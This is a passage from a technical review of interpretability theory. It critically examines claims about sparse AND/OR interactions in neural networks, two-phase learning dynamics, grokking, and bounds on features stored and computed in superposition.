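Part of the sparsity may come from the measurement. Before counting the effects, the extraction method could shift each output by up to 4 per cent of |v(N) − v(∅)| to reduce the total size of the effects. High-order effects are the most sensitive to such shifts. Chen and colleagues also found that their extraction method gave sparser interactions than the plain dividend formula.

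The comparison between counts and bounds is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the count could not have exceeded the bound. Since |A(k)|/|η^(k)| is the sum of the absolute effects of order k, the bound over all orders is the total absolute effect divided by τ, and no list of numbers can contain more entries above τ than that. With τ at 5 per cent of the largest effect, a bound of 198 means that the absolute effects added up to about ten times the largest one. This is a useful measurement of sparsity, but it requires computing every interaction, and one can then count the salient ones directly.

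Ren and colleagues suggest that the theory can guarantee sparsity without this computation. An analyst can estimate the averages with little compute by sampling some masked states for each number of visible variables, and so check monotonicity and p on longer inputs. But the order limit and η still depend on the interactions themselves.

### What an order limit of nine excludes

For these tests, Ren and colleagues set the order limit M to 9 for inputs of n = 10 words. This excludes only one of the 1,023 possible interactions, the one among all ten words.

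An OR relation over nine of the ten words shows how little this constrains a function. Let the output be 1 if any of the nine is visible and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.9 with one word visible and 1 with two or more, so monotonicity holds, and the floor holds for any p above about 0.15, which includes the whole measured range. Written as ANDs, the function has 2^9 − 1 = 511 interactions, each with an effect of +1 or −1. Effects of the same order have the same sign, so none cancel. Every assumption holds and η has its most favourable value, yet half of all possible interactions are salient. The theorem still holds because δ is large. At p = 1, δ has to be about 1.15 to accommodate the largest order totals.

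The three assumptions with M = 9 therefore do not imply sparsity for ten words. A smaller M would change this, since M = 3 allows only 175 interactions. But much of the sparsity would then come from assuming that M is small, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

There is some evidence that language models satisfy the order limit. Plots by Ren and colleagues show that high-order effects are close to zero in all three language models, though the same concern about noise removal applies. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) provide more independent support in *SPEX*. They fitted language-model outputs with parity terms instead of ANDs, and designed their method for terms of up to about five variables because most of the important terms had fewer than five. Butler and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which a few low-order parity terms closely matched the outputs. A function's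 highest order is the same whether it is written with parity terms or ANDs, so these results are also relevant to the order limit.

### The 2026 version: monotonicity and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues drop the order limit and replace the floor with a smoothness condition. They scale the outputs so that the fully masked input gives 0 and the intact input gives at most 1. Let v̄(k) be the average output with k variables visible. It must rise with k, and its second difference must satisfy

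|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

In other words, the average gain from one more visible variable can change by at most C/n from one step to the next.

The next step is an optimisation. Many combinations of AND and OR totals could produce a given curve of averages to within a small error ε. Zhang and colleagues look for the combination with the smallest sum of absolute order totals:

minimise Σ_k |A_and(k)| + |A_or(k)|, subject to |v̄(i) − h̄(i)| ≤ ε for every i

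Here h̄(i) is the average output that the interactions predict with i variables visible. Zhang and colleagues call the minimum M, but this report calls it W to avoid confusion with the order limit, which is unrelated. For a straight line that rises from 0 to 1, first-order effects are enough and W is about 1. Curves with sharp bends tend to require larger totals of opposite signs. The ORs help with curves that rise quickly and then level off, which take many ANDs to describe.

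An interaction now counts as salient if its absolute effect exceeds ε, and the bound on their number is

U = W/(ηε)

This η compares the absolute order totals, summed over all orders and both types, with the sum of all the individual absolute effects. The reasoning is the same as in the 2024 proof, except that W is the smallest sum that fits the averages, while the actual interactions must fit every masked state, so the sum of their absolute order totals may be larger than W. If one computes η from the actual interactions, U is a guaranteed upper bound only when that sum equals W.

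The bound is loose at the values measured in experiments. There, ε was about 0.02 on this scale, and Zhang and colleagues measured an average η of 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image models, which gives bounds of about 133W and 202W respectively. Ten variables allow only 2,048 AND and OR interactions, so the bound is informative only if W is below about 15 for language models or 10 for image models. Even a straight line gives a bound of well over 100, while the average counts they observed range from 10 to 79.

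For each choice of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 curves uniformly at random from those that meet the two criteria, solved the optimisation for each, and reported the 95th percentile of W. This does not prove that W is small for every such curve, and 5% of the sampled curves have a larger value than the one reported. The curves that trained networks produce may also be distributed very differently from a uniform sample, and might be easier or harder to describe.

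The 2026 result therefore proves only how the order totals relate to a count, given a curve, an error limit and a value of η. The finding that W is usually small comes from simulated curves, and the evidence that networks meet the criteria and that η is not tiny comes from measurements. For image models, Zhang and colleagues tested the criteria on 13 variables made by merging neighbouring blocks of a 5 × 5 grid, which let them run all 8,192 masked states. They counted interactions on a different set of variables, the ten most active of the 25 original blocks, so the two results describe slightly different functions.

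### How much cancellation there is

The value of η was above 0.1 for 96.6 per cent of the language-model samples and 86.9 per cent of the image samples. This rules out extreme cancellation in most cases. But the bound at η = 0.1 is 500W. With ten variables, that bound is informative only if W is below about 4.

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to two language models and separated the interactions found in both from those found in only one. The shared interactions numbered between 2 and 22 and mostly pushed the output in the same direction. The others numbered between 58 and 78, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. These results are compatible with a moderate η, because Lou and colleagues pooled all orders, and effects that cancel between orders do not lower η. But the results do suggest that most interactions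 on a typical list cancel out, and Lou and colleagues liken these to noise. Even on a short list, therefore, only a minority of the interactions may matter.

### Where sparsity fails

Ren and colleagues describe several kinds of function whose interactions are not sparse. One is any function with random noise in its outputs, because the noise variance in an effect doubles with each variable added to the set. Suppose that the largest real effect is 1, the threshold is 0.05, and each output contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. About half of the 638 sets with five or more variables would then appear salient, even if none had a real effect.

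Such noise hardly changes the averages, so a noisy function can still be monotonic and smooth. In the 2026 version, only the error limit ε and the measured η guard against this noise. Kang, Butler and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for finding sparse AND terms fails in practice because the overlapping terms amplify noise. They chose parity terms partly to avoid this.

Parity, which needs an AND effect for every set of variables, violates monotonicity because the output flips with each additional variable. Ren and colleagues also trained a small network to detect whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and the measured p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. At such a high p, the floor is so low that it allows almost any drop in confidence. They reported no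 accuracy on other sequences, so the network may have memorised some of the answers, but its outputs clearly depended on nearly all the digits at once.

Ren and colleagues propose treating a wide OR relation, such as the one for recognising sky, as a single concept and removing it before looking for ANDs. The combined AND-OR description does this automatically. The fix is sensible, but it also shows that whether a function is sparse depends partly on which relations the analyst allows.

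Another of their examples is a periodic function, v(S) = sin(Σ_{i∈S} x_i), and here the answer depends on the step size. If each visible variable adds an angle x, the effect of a set of k variables can be no larger in absolute value than

(2 |sin(x/2)|)^k

For a step of 6 degrees, the expression in brackets is about 0.1, so the ceiling drops about tenfold with each order and only the lowest orders matter. At 60 degrees the expression is 1, so the ceiling is the same at every order. At 90 degrees it is 1.41, and the ceiling for ten variables is 32, even though the output stays between −1 and 1. A periodic network output is therefore a problem only if masking moves it through a large part of a cycle.

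### Does sparsity come from the task?

Ren and colleagues write that the essential reason interactions are sparse is the property of the task, not the network's architecture or the sparsity of its weights or activations. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because their two criteria do not involve architecture. That conclusion does not follow, because a theorem without architecture in its premises applies to any network that satisfies them, but leaves open why some networks do and others do not.

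The premises concern a network's outputs on masked inputs, not the task itself, and the training data may contain nothing like a photograph with blocks of activations replaced by a constant. Two classifiers could agree on every real photograph and still behave quite differently when parts are masked. If the task includes recognising partly hidden objects, as Ren and colleagues have in mind, it does influence the outputs on masked inputs. But how a network extends this ability to artificial masking can still depend on its architecture and training.

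A model's architecture alone can also make its interactions sparse. If a model's log odds are a weighted sum of its ten inputs, it has at most ten interactions, all of order 1, whatever its task. Such a model would still have sparse interactions if it were trained on parity, but it would perform badly.

The experiments do support the weaker claim that sparsity is not limited to one architecture. Ren and colleagues observed it in fully connected networks, convolutional image classifiers, networks for 3D point clouds and recurrent language networks. On images of handwritten digits, enlarging the image regions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels made no clear difference. The large p in the parity experiment suggests that the task matters too. But nearly all the other tasks were ordinary classification or next-word prediction, so the experiments varied architecture much more than task. Training the same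 few architectures on tasks with deliberately different structures, and on random labels, would better separate the effects of architecture and task.

Lou and colleagues found substantial overlap between interactions in models from different families, such as Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma, and argue that shared architecture or ancestry is unlikely to fully explain it. But these models are all transformers and learned from broadly similar text. The task, the data or the common features of the architectures could each have contributed to the overlap.

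*Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) explains the role of tasks differently. It argues that most functions of practical interest are compositions of a few simpler ones, each of which depends on only a few inputs, and that networks succeed because they can exploit this structure. This explanation depends on the network as well as the task. A network that learns a compositionally sparse task may still have many interactions. For example, the parity of ten digits can be computed as a chain of nine two-digit comparisons, but writing it with ANDs takes 1,023 terms.

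## Why networks would learn simple interactions first

The proofs of sparsity describe a network at a single moment, usually after training. They don't explain how the network came to have those interactions and not others. Quanshi Zhang's group proposes that training first reduces a network to interactions among a few input variables and then adds larger ones, and that overfitting begins with the larger ones. Overfitting means learning details of the training examples that do not apply to new examples. The observation behind this account is fairly solid, but the mathematical explanation is weaker than the group presents it, and the link with overfitting does not hold on some tasks.

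### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the total strength of the salient interactions of each order at several points during training. Before training, most of the strength was in the middle orders. In the first phase, the middle- and high-order interactions weakened while the low-order ones strengthened, until most networks had little left but interactions of the lowest orders. In the second phase, interactions of higher and higher order reappeared. The pattern appeared in image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet and three sizes of VGG), in two small BERT models that judged the sentiment of film reviews, and in DGCNN, which classifies 3D point clouds.

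In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren and colleagues report the same two phases. In one run, they trained VGG-16 for 256 epochs, or passes through the training data, on 50 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. They then took 50 test images, divided an inner layer's activation map into an 8 × 8 grid and used ten regions near its centre as the variables. For other runs, they randomly reset 1 per cent of the training labels in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, and 5 per cent in a dataset of birds, to make overfitting more pronounced. The Tiny-ImageNet run is more informative than these because they describe no such change to its labels.

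The plots show each order's strength relative to the average over all orders, so high-order interactions can appear to shrink when they are only growing more slowly than the average.

The second phase begins at about the time that the gap between test loss and training loss starts to grow, partly because Zhang and colleagues used that epoch as the boundary between the phases. Their finding that most networks had lost their higher-order interactions just before that epoch depends less on this definition. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so the widening gap did not mean that the networks were getting worse.

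In a separate experiment, several small classifiers were trained with wrong labels on 0.17 per cent of the training images. The classifiers used interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled images than on ordinary ones. This is good evidence that memorising an exception tends to take high-order interactions, but it doesn't show that most high-order interactions come from memorising exceptions.

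The totals for each order also don't show what happens to individual interactions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tracked these in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*. Their variables were the ten directions along which an inner layer's activations varied most, rather than image patches. For each input, they took the 100 interactions that were strongest at any point in training. In VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, an average of 28 grew steadily, 26 grew and then faded, 27 changed sign, 13 fluctuated and 6 only faded. In ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, only 4 grew steadily, while 39 grew and then faded. High-order interactions mostly fluctuated or faded after growing, so at least for these variables, many of the complex patterns that appear during training do not last.

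### Why middle orders dominate before training

Ten variables form 10 sets of one, 45 sets of two, 252 sets of five and a single set of ten. Zhang and colleagues assume that every interaction in an untrained network is random noise with the same variance. The expected total strength of all interactions of a given size is then proportional to the number of sets of that size, which peaks at five. Under this assumption, five-variable interactions have the highest total strength only because there are more of them, and a typical one is no stronger than a typical single-variable interaction.

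The group's explanation of the second phase assumes instead that the noise variance in an effect doubles with each added variable. If this held for an untrained network, the total strength would be proportional to C(10, k) · 2^(k/2), which peaks at k = 6. Both assumptions put the peak near the middle, but they cannot both describe the same network, and neither follows from how researchers initialise weights.

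*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the group, uses "order" in a different sense, so its result only appears to contradict the claim that networks learn simple interactions first. In that paper, order is the number of other variables that are visible while one measures how a given pair interacts, and the measure averages over every choice of those other variables. The paper found that low-order and high-order interactions were strong and middle-order ones weak. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, this was true throughout training.

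For any pair chosen from ten variables, there is one way to show none of the other eight, one way to show all eight, and 70 ways to show four. Positive and negative effects can cancel when averaged over those 70 cases, which lowers the middle of the curve. Adding up absolute strengths over the 252 possible sets of five variables raises the middle, so both results could be true of the same network.

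### The argument from noise

The group first argued from noise in the input. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts of Different Complexities*, Liu, Deng and colleagues set each variable's baseline a distance τ from its actual value and added independent Gaussian noise ε_i with standard deviation σ. In the simplest case, the noise multiplies an interaction's effect by a factor of 1 + ε_i/τ for each of its k variables. Each factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + (σ/τ)², so the variance of their product is

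(1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1

If σ is half of τ, this is 0.25 for one variable and 8.3 for ten. If σ is a tenth of τ, the values are 0.01 and 0.105, so growth is close to linear when the noise is small. Liu and colleagues argue that an unstable interaction varies from one dog photograph to the next and is therefore harder to learn. In eight networks trained on images or tables, they found that low-order interactions came to resemble their final values sooner than high-order ones.

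Ren and colleagues apply the noise to the outputs instead. They start from the fact that independent noise of variance σ² in each masked output gives an effect of order k a noise variance of 2^k σ².

They then treat learning as a regression problem. Let J_T(S) be 1 if all the variables in T are visible in the masked state S, and 0 otherwise. The network's output in that state is the sum of w_T J_T(S) over all sets T, where w_T is the effect of T. The target y_S is the output of the finished network in the same state. To represent an unfinished network, they add noise to every J_T, with variance 2^|T| σ² and no correlation between sets. Averaged over this noise, the squared error is

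mean over S of (y_S − Σ_T w_T J_T(S))² + σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

The second term acts as a penalty on large effects, and the penalty doubles with each variable in the set. Writing J for the table of all the J_T(S) values and w\* for the finished network's effects, the best solution is

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2^n diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w\*

where c lists the noise variances 2^|T| σ². When σ² is 0, ŵ equals w\*.

Finally, Ren and colleagues assume that σ² falls as training proceeds. In their account, the network moves from its random starting point to the solution for a large σ² during the first phase, and the solution changes as σ² falls during the second.

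A two-patch example shows what the formula does. Suppose that the finished network adds 1 to the output when the muzzle and the eye are both visible, and nothing otherwise. Solving the regression for several values of σ² gives:

| Noise σ² | Effect of each single patch | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the solution approximates the pair with two single-patch effects that the finished network does not have. As the noise falls, these fade and the pair replaces them. This prediction is more specific than a general drift towards higher orders, and researchers could test it on individual interactions. In their 2025 study, Ren and colleagues found many interactions that grew and then faded, but high-order interactions often did so too, and a falling penalty does little to explain why the highest orders would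 fade.

The argument is weakest where it derives the penalty from noisy outputs. J_T is multiplied by w_T in the output, so if the noise in an effect has variance 2^k σ², the noise in J_T has variance 2^k σ²/w_T². Ren and colleagues drop the division by w_T². Keeping it and letting w_T vary makes the penalty for each set 2^k σ² regardless of the effect's size, so the noise no longer suppresses any effects.

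Assuming that the noise terms are independent also changes the problem. The terms all come from the same outputs, and on the intact photograph they add up to the noise in one output, which has variance σ². If they were independent, their sum for ten variables would have variance 3^10 σ², or about 59,000σ². The derivation therefore shows what would happen if training penalised high orders in this way, but it doesn't show that training does penalise them this way.

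### What the theory predicts and what it fits

Ren and colleagues compared the solution with the measured distribution of strength over orders at several epochs and found a close match. They took the target effects w\* from the salient interactions of the finished network, and at each epoch they chose the value of σ² that gave the best fit.

The theory therefore does not predict that high-order interactions will return. They return in its solution because the theory takes the finished network as its target, and that network has them. If someone stopped training halfway, the half-trained network would become the target, and the theory would describe the same early epochs differently.

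The fit is still of some interest, because a single adjustable number reproduces a distribution over ten orders fairly well and falls as training goes on. But many penalties that rise with order would produce a similar series of curves, so the fit gives little support to the doubling in particular. Fitting the same data with a penalty proportional to k would show whether the doubling matters. A stricter test would be to estimate how σ² falls in one network and use that schedule, unchanged, for another. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how σ² is related to training.

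They also claim that the preference for low orders weakens steadily as σ² falls, whatever the target. They support this with numerical checks for several values of n but give no proof.

### Frequencies, staircases and sensitivity

Other researchers have observed a similar order of learning without using interactions. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks to fit sums of sine waves and found that the networks learned the low frequencies first. They also found that high frequencies require more finely tuned weights.

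The mechanism is fairly clear in very wide networks, where training is almost linear. The error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ληt), where t is the number of steps, η is the step size and λ depends on the pattern. If λ is 100 times smaller for one pattern than for another, the network takes 100 times as long to learn it. For inputs that take only two values, the patterns are the parity functions. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved that λ depends only on the order of the parity and never increases from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next. One can calculate λ from the architecture before training starts and so predict how long each pattern will take to learn, although networks of ordinary width can depart from this prediction.

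Liu and colleagues suggest that networks learn low frequencies first because they learn low-order interactions first. Their reason is that low frequencies and low-order interactions are both less sensitive to noise. They argue by analogy and do not derive either result from the other.

Abbe and colleagues (2021), in *The Staircase Property*, give a different reason for learning simple terms first, which is that they make complex ones easier to find. Consider this function of variables that are each +1 or −1:

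x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first term is correlated with a single variable, so gradient descent can find it easily. Once the network responds to x₁, it needs only one more variable to find the second term, and then one more to find the third. A network can't learn the product x₁x₂x₃ alone in these steps, because the product isn't correlated with any one or two of its variables. In later work, Abbe and colleagues defined a function's leap as the largest number of new variables that a network must find at once. They conjectured that training time grows roughly as the number of input variables raised to the power of the leap, with a minimum power of 2, and proved a version of this for certain two-layer networks.

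In *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) study sensitivity, or how often changing one input changes the output. They proved that if a transformer's output is sensitive to many parts of a long input, small changes to its weights will destroy that behaviour. Such solutions are hard to find and keep during training. This resembles the idea that noisy weights suppress complex interactions, but Hahn and Rofin derive their result from the transformer architecture.

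These theories agree that parity is hard. They disagree with a ranking by order when it comes to large ANDs:

| Function | Highest order | Leap | Average number of single changes that alter the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of ten variables | 10 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Parity of ten variables | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AND of ten variables has a leap of 1 because its Fourier expansion includes every smaller set, though the coefficients are tiny, so a network may still learn it slowly. It is also very insensitive, because its output is the same in all but one of the 1,024 masked states. Evidence that networks are slow to learn sensitive functions or large leaps therefore doesn't show that they are slow to learn high-order ANDs in general. Interactions also describe masked versions of a single input, whereas the other theories describe a function over the whole range of inputs.

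### Fine-tuning language models

The two-phase account first covered networks trained from random weights. In May 2026, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues extended it in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* to supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained language model learns from further examples of prompts and responses. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on legal questions, general instructions or emotion labels for Reddit comments. For each prompt, they extracted the interactions behind the first token of the response.

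The interactions that disappeared mostly did so within about 1,000 training steps. They were mainly high-order, and their positive and negative effects almost cancelled. A second model fine-tuned on the same data had almost none of them. The surviving interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of them, weighted by strength. Many new high-order interactions then appeared, which also tended to cancel, and the gap between test and training loss grew.

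This looks like the two-phase pattern with a different starting point. But the definitions exaggerate the contrast between the stages. Zhang and colleagues count an interaction as preserved only if it stays salient at every measured step, and count every other current interaction as newly emerged, so an old interaction that falls below the threshold once and then returns counts as new. They also call an interaction generalisable if the second model has it, which doesn't show that it works on new examples.

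The researchers conclude that the useful stage is extremely short and that large fine-tuning datasets may add little. However, each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000, which is more than one pass through the 58,000 Reddit comments and more than four through the 15,000 general instructions. Training continued for 30 passes. The later stage therefore shows the effect of repeating the same examples, a common cause of overfitting. It provides little evidence about the value of a larger dataset in which most examples are new.

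### Delayed generalisation

Networks sometimes need high-order interactions to generalise, so these interactions are not always a sign of overfitting. One example is the task of computing the parity of ten binary digits, where each 1 counts as a visible variable and each 0 as a masked one. A score made only from interactions of order nine or less has no correlation with the right answer over the 1,024 possible strings, so a network whose score follows the parity rule must have an interaction of order ten.

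The timing can also contradict the two-phase account. Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. It fitted the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest. This delayed generalisation is now commonly called grokking. The general rule comes to dominate the network's behaviour long after the network has memorised the examples. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that in modular addition the mechanism behind the general solution develops gradually, while the network still performs poorly on new examples.

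The order of interactions cannot be used to detect this change if the input variables are the two numbers in the sum. In addition modulo 97, knowing only one number leaves all 97 answers equally likely, so the log odds of the correct answer are about −4.6. They rise only when both numbers are visible, so an ideal network has a single interaction, of order two. A network that has only memorised that sum could have exactly the same interaction. The two networks differ in how they behave on sums outside their training data.

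Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed delayed generalisation on sparse parity, in which the label depends on the parity of a few digits in a longer string. If three of 40 digits matter, the correct rule needs interactions of order three. A score made from single digits and pairs has 821 parameters, counting the constant, and by a standard estimate it can fit random labels on up to about 1,600 strings. A network could therefore memorise 1,000 examples using interactions of order one and two, and learn the third-order interaction that generalises only later. It could also memorise them using many high-order interactions, in which case the typical order would fall as it learned the rule. Measuring the interactions before and after the network generalises would show which of these happens.

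Ren and colleagues propose treating the growth of high-order interactions on a training example as a sign of overfitting, and using it to decide when to remove examples or stop training early. That may work for photographs with a few wrong labels, but on parity it could stop training just as the network began to learn the rule. The staircase theory handles parity better because it predicts that a network will take a long time to learn any pattern that has no simpler steps leading to it, whether or not the pattern generalises.

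## How many features and facts fit in a layer

The main theorems about features as directions give limits on how many features one layer can hold in a form the next layer can use, and on how many facts a weight matrix can store.

### A feature as a direction

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out a simple form of the linear representation hypothesis. In a layer with d units, each feature i has a direction a_i, which is a list of d numbers. If z_i is the strength of feature i on a given input, the activations are

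f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

The activations for a photograph of a floppy-eared dog on grass would therefore be the sum of the "dog", "floppy ears" and "grass" directions, each multiplied by its strength. The strengths can depend on the pixels in a complicated way, but the activations must be a linear function of the strengths.

On its own, this equation rules out very little. If each unit's activation counts as a feature, any activations are a sum of d directions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The hypothesis is substantial only if the features must also be meaningful properties of the input, or if only a few of them can be active at once.

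*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the equation above holds. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with the activations gives z_i to within a small error ε. A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Accessibility matters because a unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can read such a feature in one step.

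The probe for feature i gives

b_i · f = Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j)

Ideally b_i · a_i is 1 and all the other dot products are 0. Any of the others that isn't 0 causes interference, because other active features then change the reading. Two feature directions don't have to be perpendicular to avoid interference, as long as each is perpendicular to the other feature's probe. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away, the probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly and the probe (0, 1.25) reads "happy" perfectly.

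The example also shows that the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the direction that adds it to the activations. Garg and colleagues give an extreme case where all the feature directions are nearly parallel and each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to its own direction, yet every reading is accurate. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to 1, each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its feature, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

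### Three features in two dimensions

When a layer has more features than dimensions, no choice of probes can remove all the interference. The simplest case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. The table below shows the readings when each direction serves as its own probe. The last column shows them after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

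| Strengths of the three features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference. With two active, their readings are too low, and a weak feature's reading can drop to zero. With all three at full strength, the activations are the same as when none is active, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

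In the third row, however, the activations still contain the information, because they lie between a₁ and a₂ and only one combination of those two directions produces them. A decoder can first work out which two directions the activations lie between, then solve for the exact strengths, 1 and 0.5. That decoder is not linear, and a single unit in the next layer cannot do the same.

### Why so many directions fit

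A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give a standard proof using random directions. Let every entry of every direction be +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin toss. Each direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is the average of d random signs, which is usually close to 0. The probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most

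2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs among m directions, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). This is below δ if

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

About 6,450 dimensions are enough for a million directions with every dot product below 0.1, allowing a 1 per cent chance of failure. About 12,000 are enough for a million million directions, so squaring the number of features less than doubles this number of dimensions.

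But interference from several active features can add up. If at most k features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1, the error in a reading is less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, and substituting this into the formula gives Garg and colleagues' upper bound, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m.

The lower bound from Garg and colleagues is more surprising. For any choice of directions and probes, reading every feature linearly takes at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. To prove this, they arrange all the dot products b_i · a_j in an m × m table, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, so all its rows can be built from d of them. A 2003 theorem by Alon shows that a low-rank table with 1s on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry somewhere else. Garg and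 colleagues apply it to every large enough group of features, so each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that at least 2k features interfere with the reading of some feature. At least k of them push the reading in the same direction, and an input with exactly k of these active produces too large an error.

Adding a bias or a ReLU improves this bound by at most a constant factor. If a ReLU could separate the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, so could a threshold on the plain reading, and Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for thresholds.

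### Compressed sensing

Without the requirement of linear reading, far fewer dimensions are enough. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long, mostly zero list from a small number of weighted sums. Among all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activations, the standard decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, much as Quanshi Zhang's group chooses between AND and OR descriptions. With suitable directions, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions allow exact recovery. For a million features, leaving out the unknown constant factors, the three expressions give:

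| Active features k | Any decoder: k log(m/k) | Linear, lower bound: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear, upper bound: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 100 | 921 | 20,000 | 138,155 |

Only the growth down each column is meaningful. When the number of active features grows tenfold, the compressed-sensing decoder requires about eight times as many dimensions, while linear reading requires 40 to 100 times as many.

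The linear bounds cover every possible combination of active features, including the least favourable. On a typical input, positive and negative interference partly cancel. For a million features with random directions, ten of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, the argument above needs about 25,800 dimensions to guarantee accurate readings on every input. A similar calculation for a single fixed input gives about 1,530 dimensions for a 99 per cent chance that all million readings are accurate. A network that can tolerate occasional errors may therefore need far fewer dimensions than the quadratic bound suggests, provided the features that occur together are not the ones that interfere most.

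Compressed sensing also bears on whether researchers can find the directions. Klindt and colleagues argue that a network trained for classification recovers the underlying features only up to a linear mixing, and that sparsity makes it possible to separate them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness result. If at most K features are active on any input and their directions are sufficiently distinct, no other set of directions can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features per input. A smaller set of directions must use at least 2K features on some input. They give the example of a vocabulary with a single word for "sidewalk and tree". This saves a word when describing both together, but describing a tree without a sidewalk then takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk".

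The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, with widely varying strengths. Real data are unlikely to meet this condition, since few texts combine, for example, chess notation and French tax law. Peng and colleagues also stress that the theorem does not show that such features exist, and they note that its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

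### Computing with features in superposition

A layer may be able to hold more features than it can usefully compute with. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network must output its m input features in a particular new order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs different parameters, so a typical order requires at least log₂(m!) bits of parameters. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would need at least 1,520 units to store them.

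Adler and Shavit show that tasks like this one, and computing a chosen list of ANDs between pairs of features, require on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons for m′ output features. This means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas n dimensions can store exponentially many. They also construct networks that compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs with about √m′ log m′ neurons per layer, which is close to this lower bound. The construction assumes that at most two input features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by up to about v·2^v·log m, where v·2^v is 10,240 when v is 10.

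*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must compute the AND of every pair among m features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. The paper's method instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and makes it respond only when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

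Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to a random 5 per cent of them. A typical pair of features then shares 25 neurons. If the first feature and some third feature are active but the second is not, about 1.25 of those 25 neurons respond by accident, so the reading is about 0.05 when it should be 0. Hänni and colleagues prove that if only a fixed number of features are active and each input feature has its own input unit, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m.

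This does not break Adler and Shavit's limit. Their counting argument does not apply here because "every pair" is always the same task, so the weights don't have to record which pairs matter. The read-off vectors contain that information, and a later layer that uses particular pairs has to store it in its own weights.

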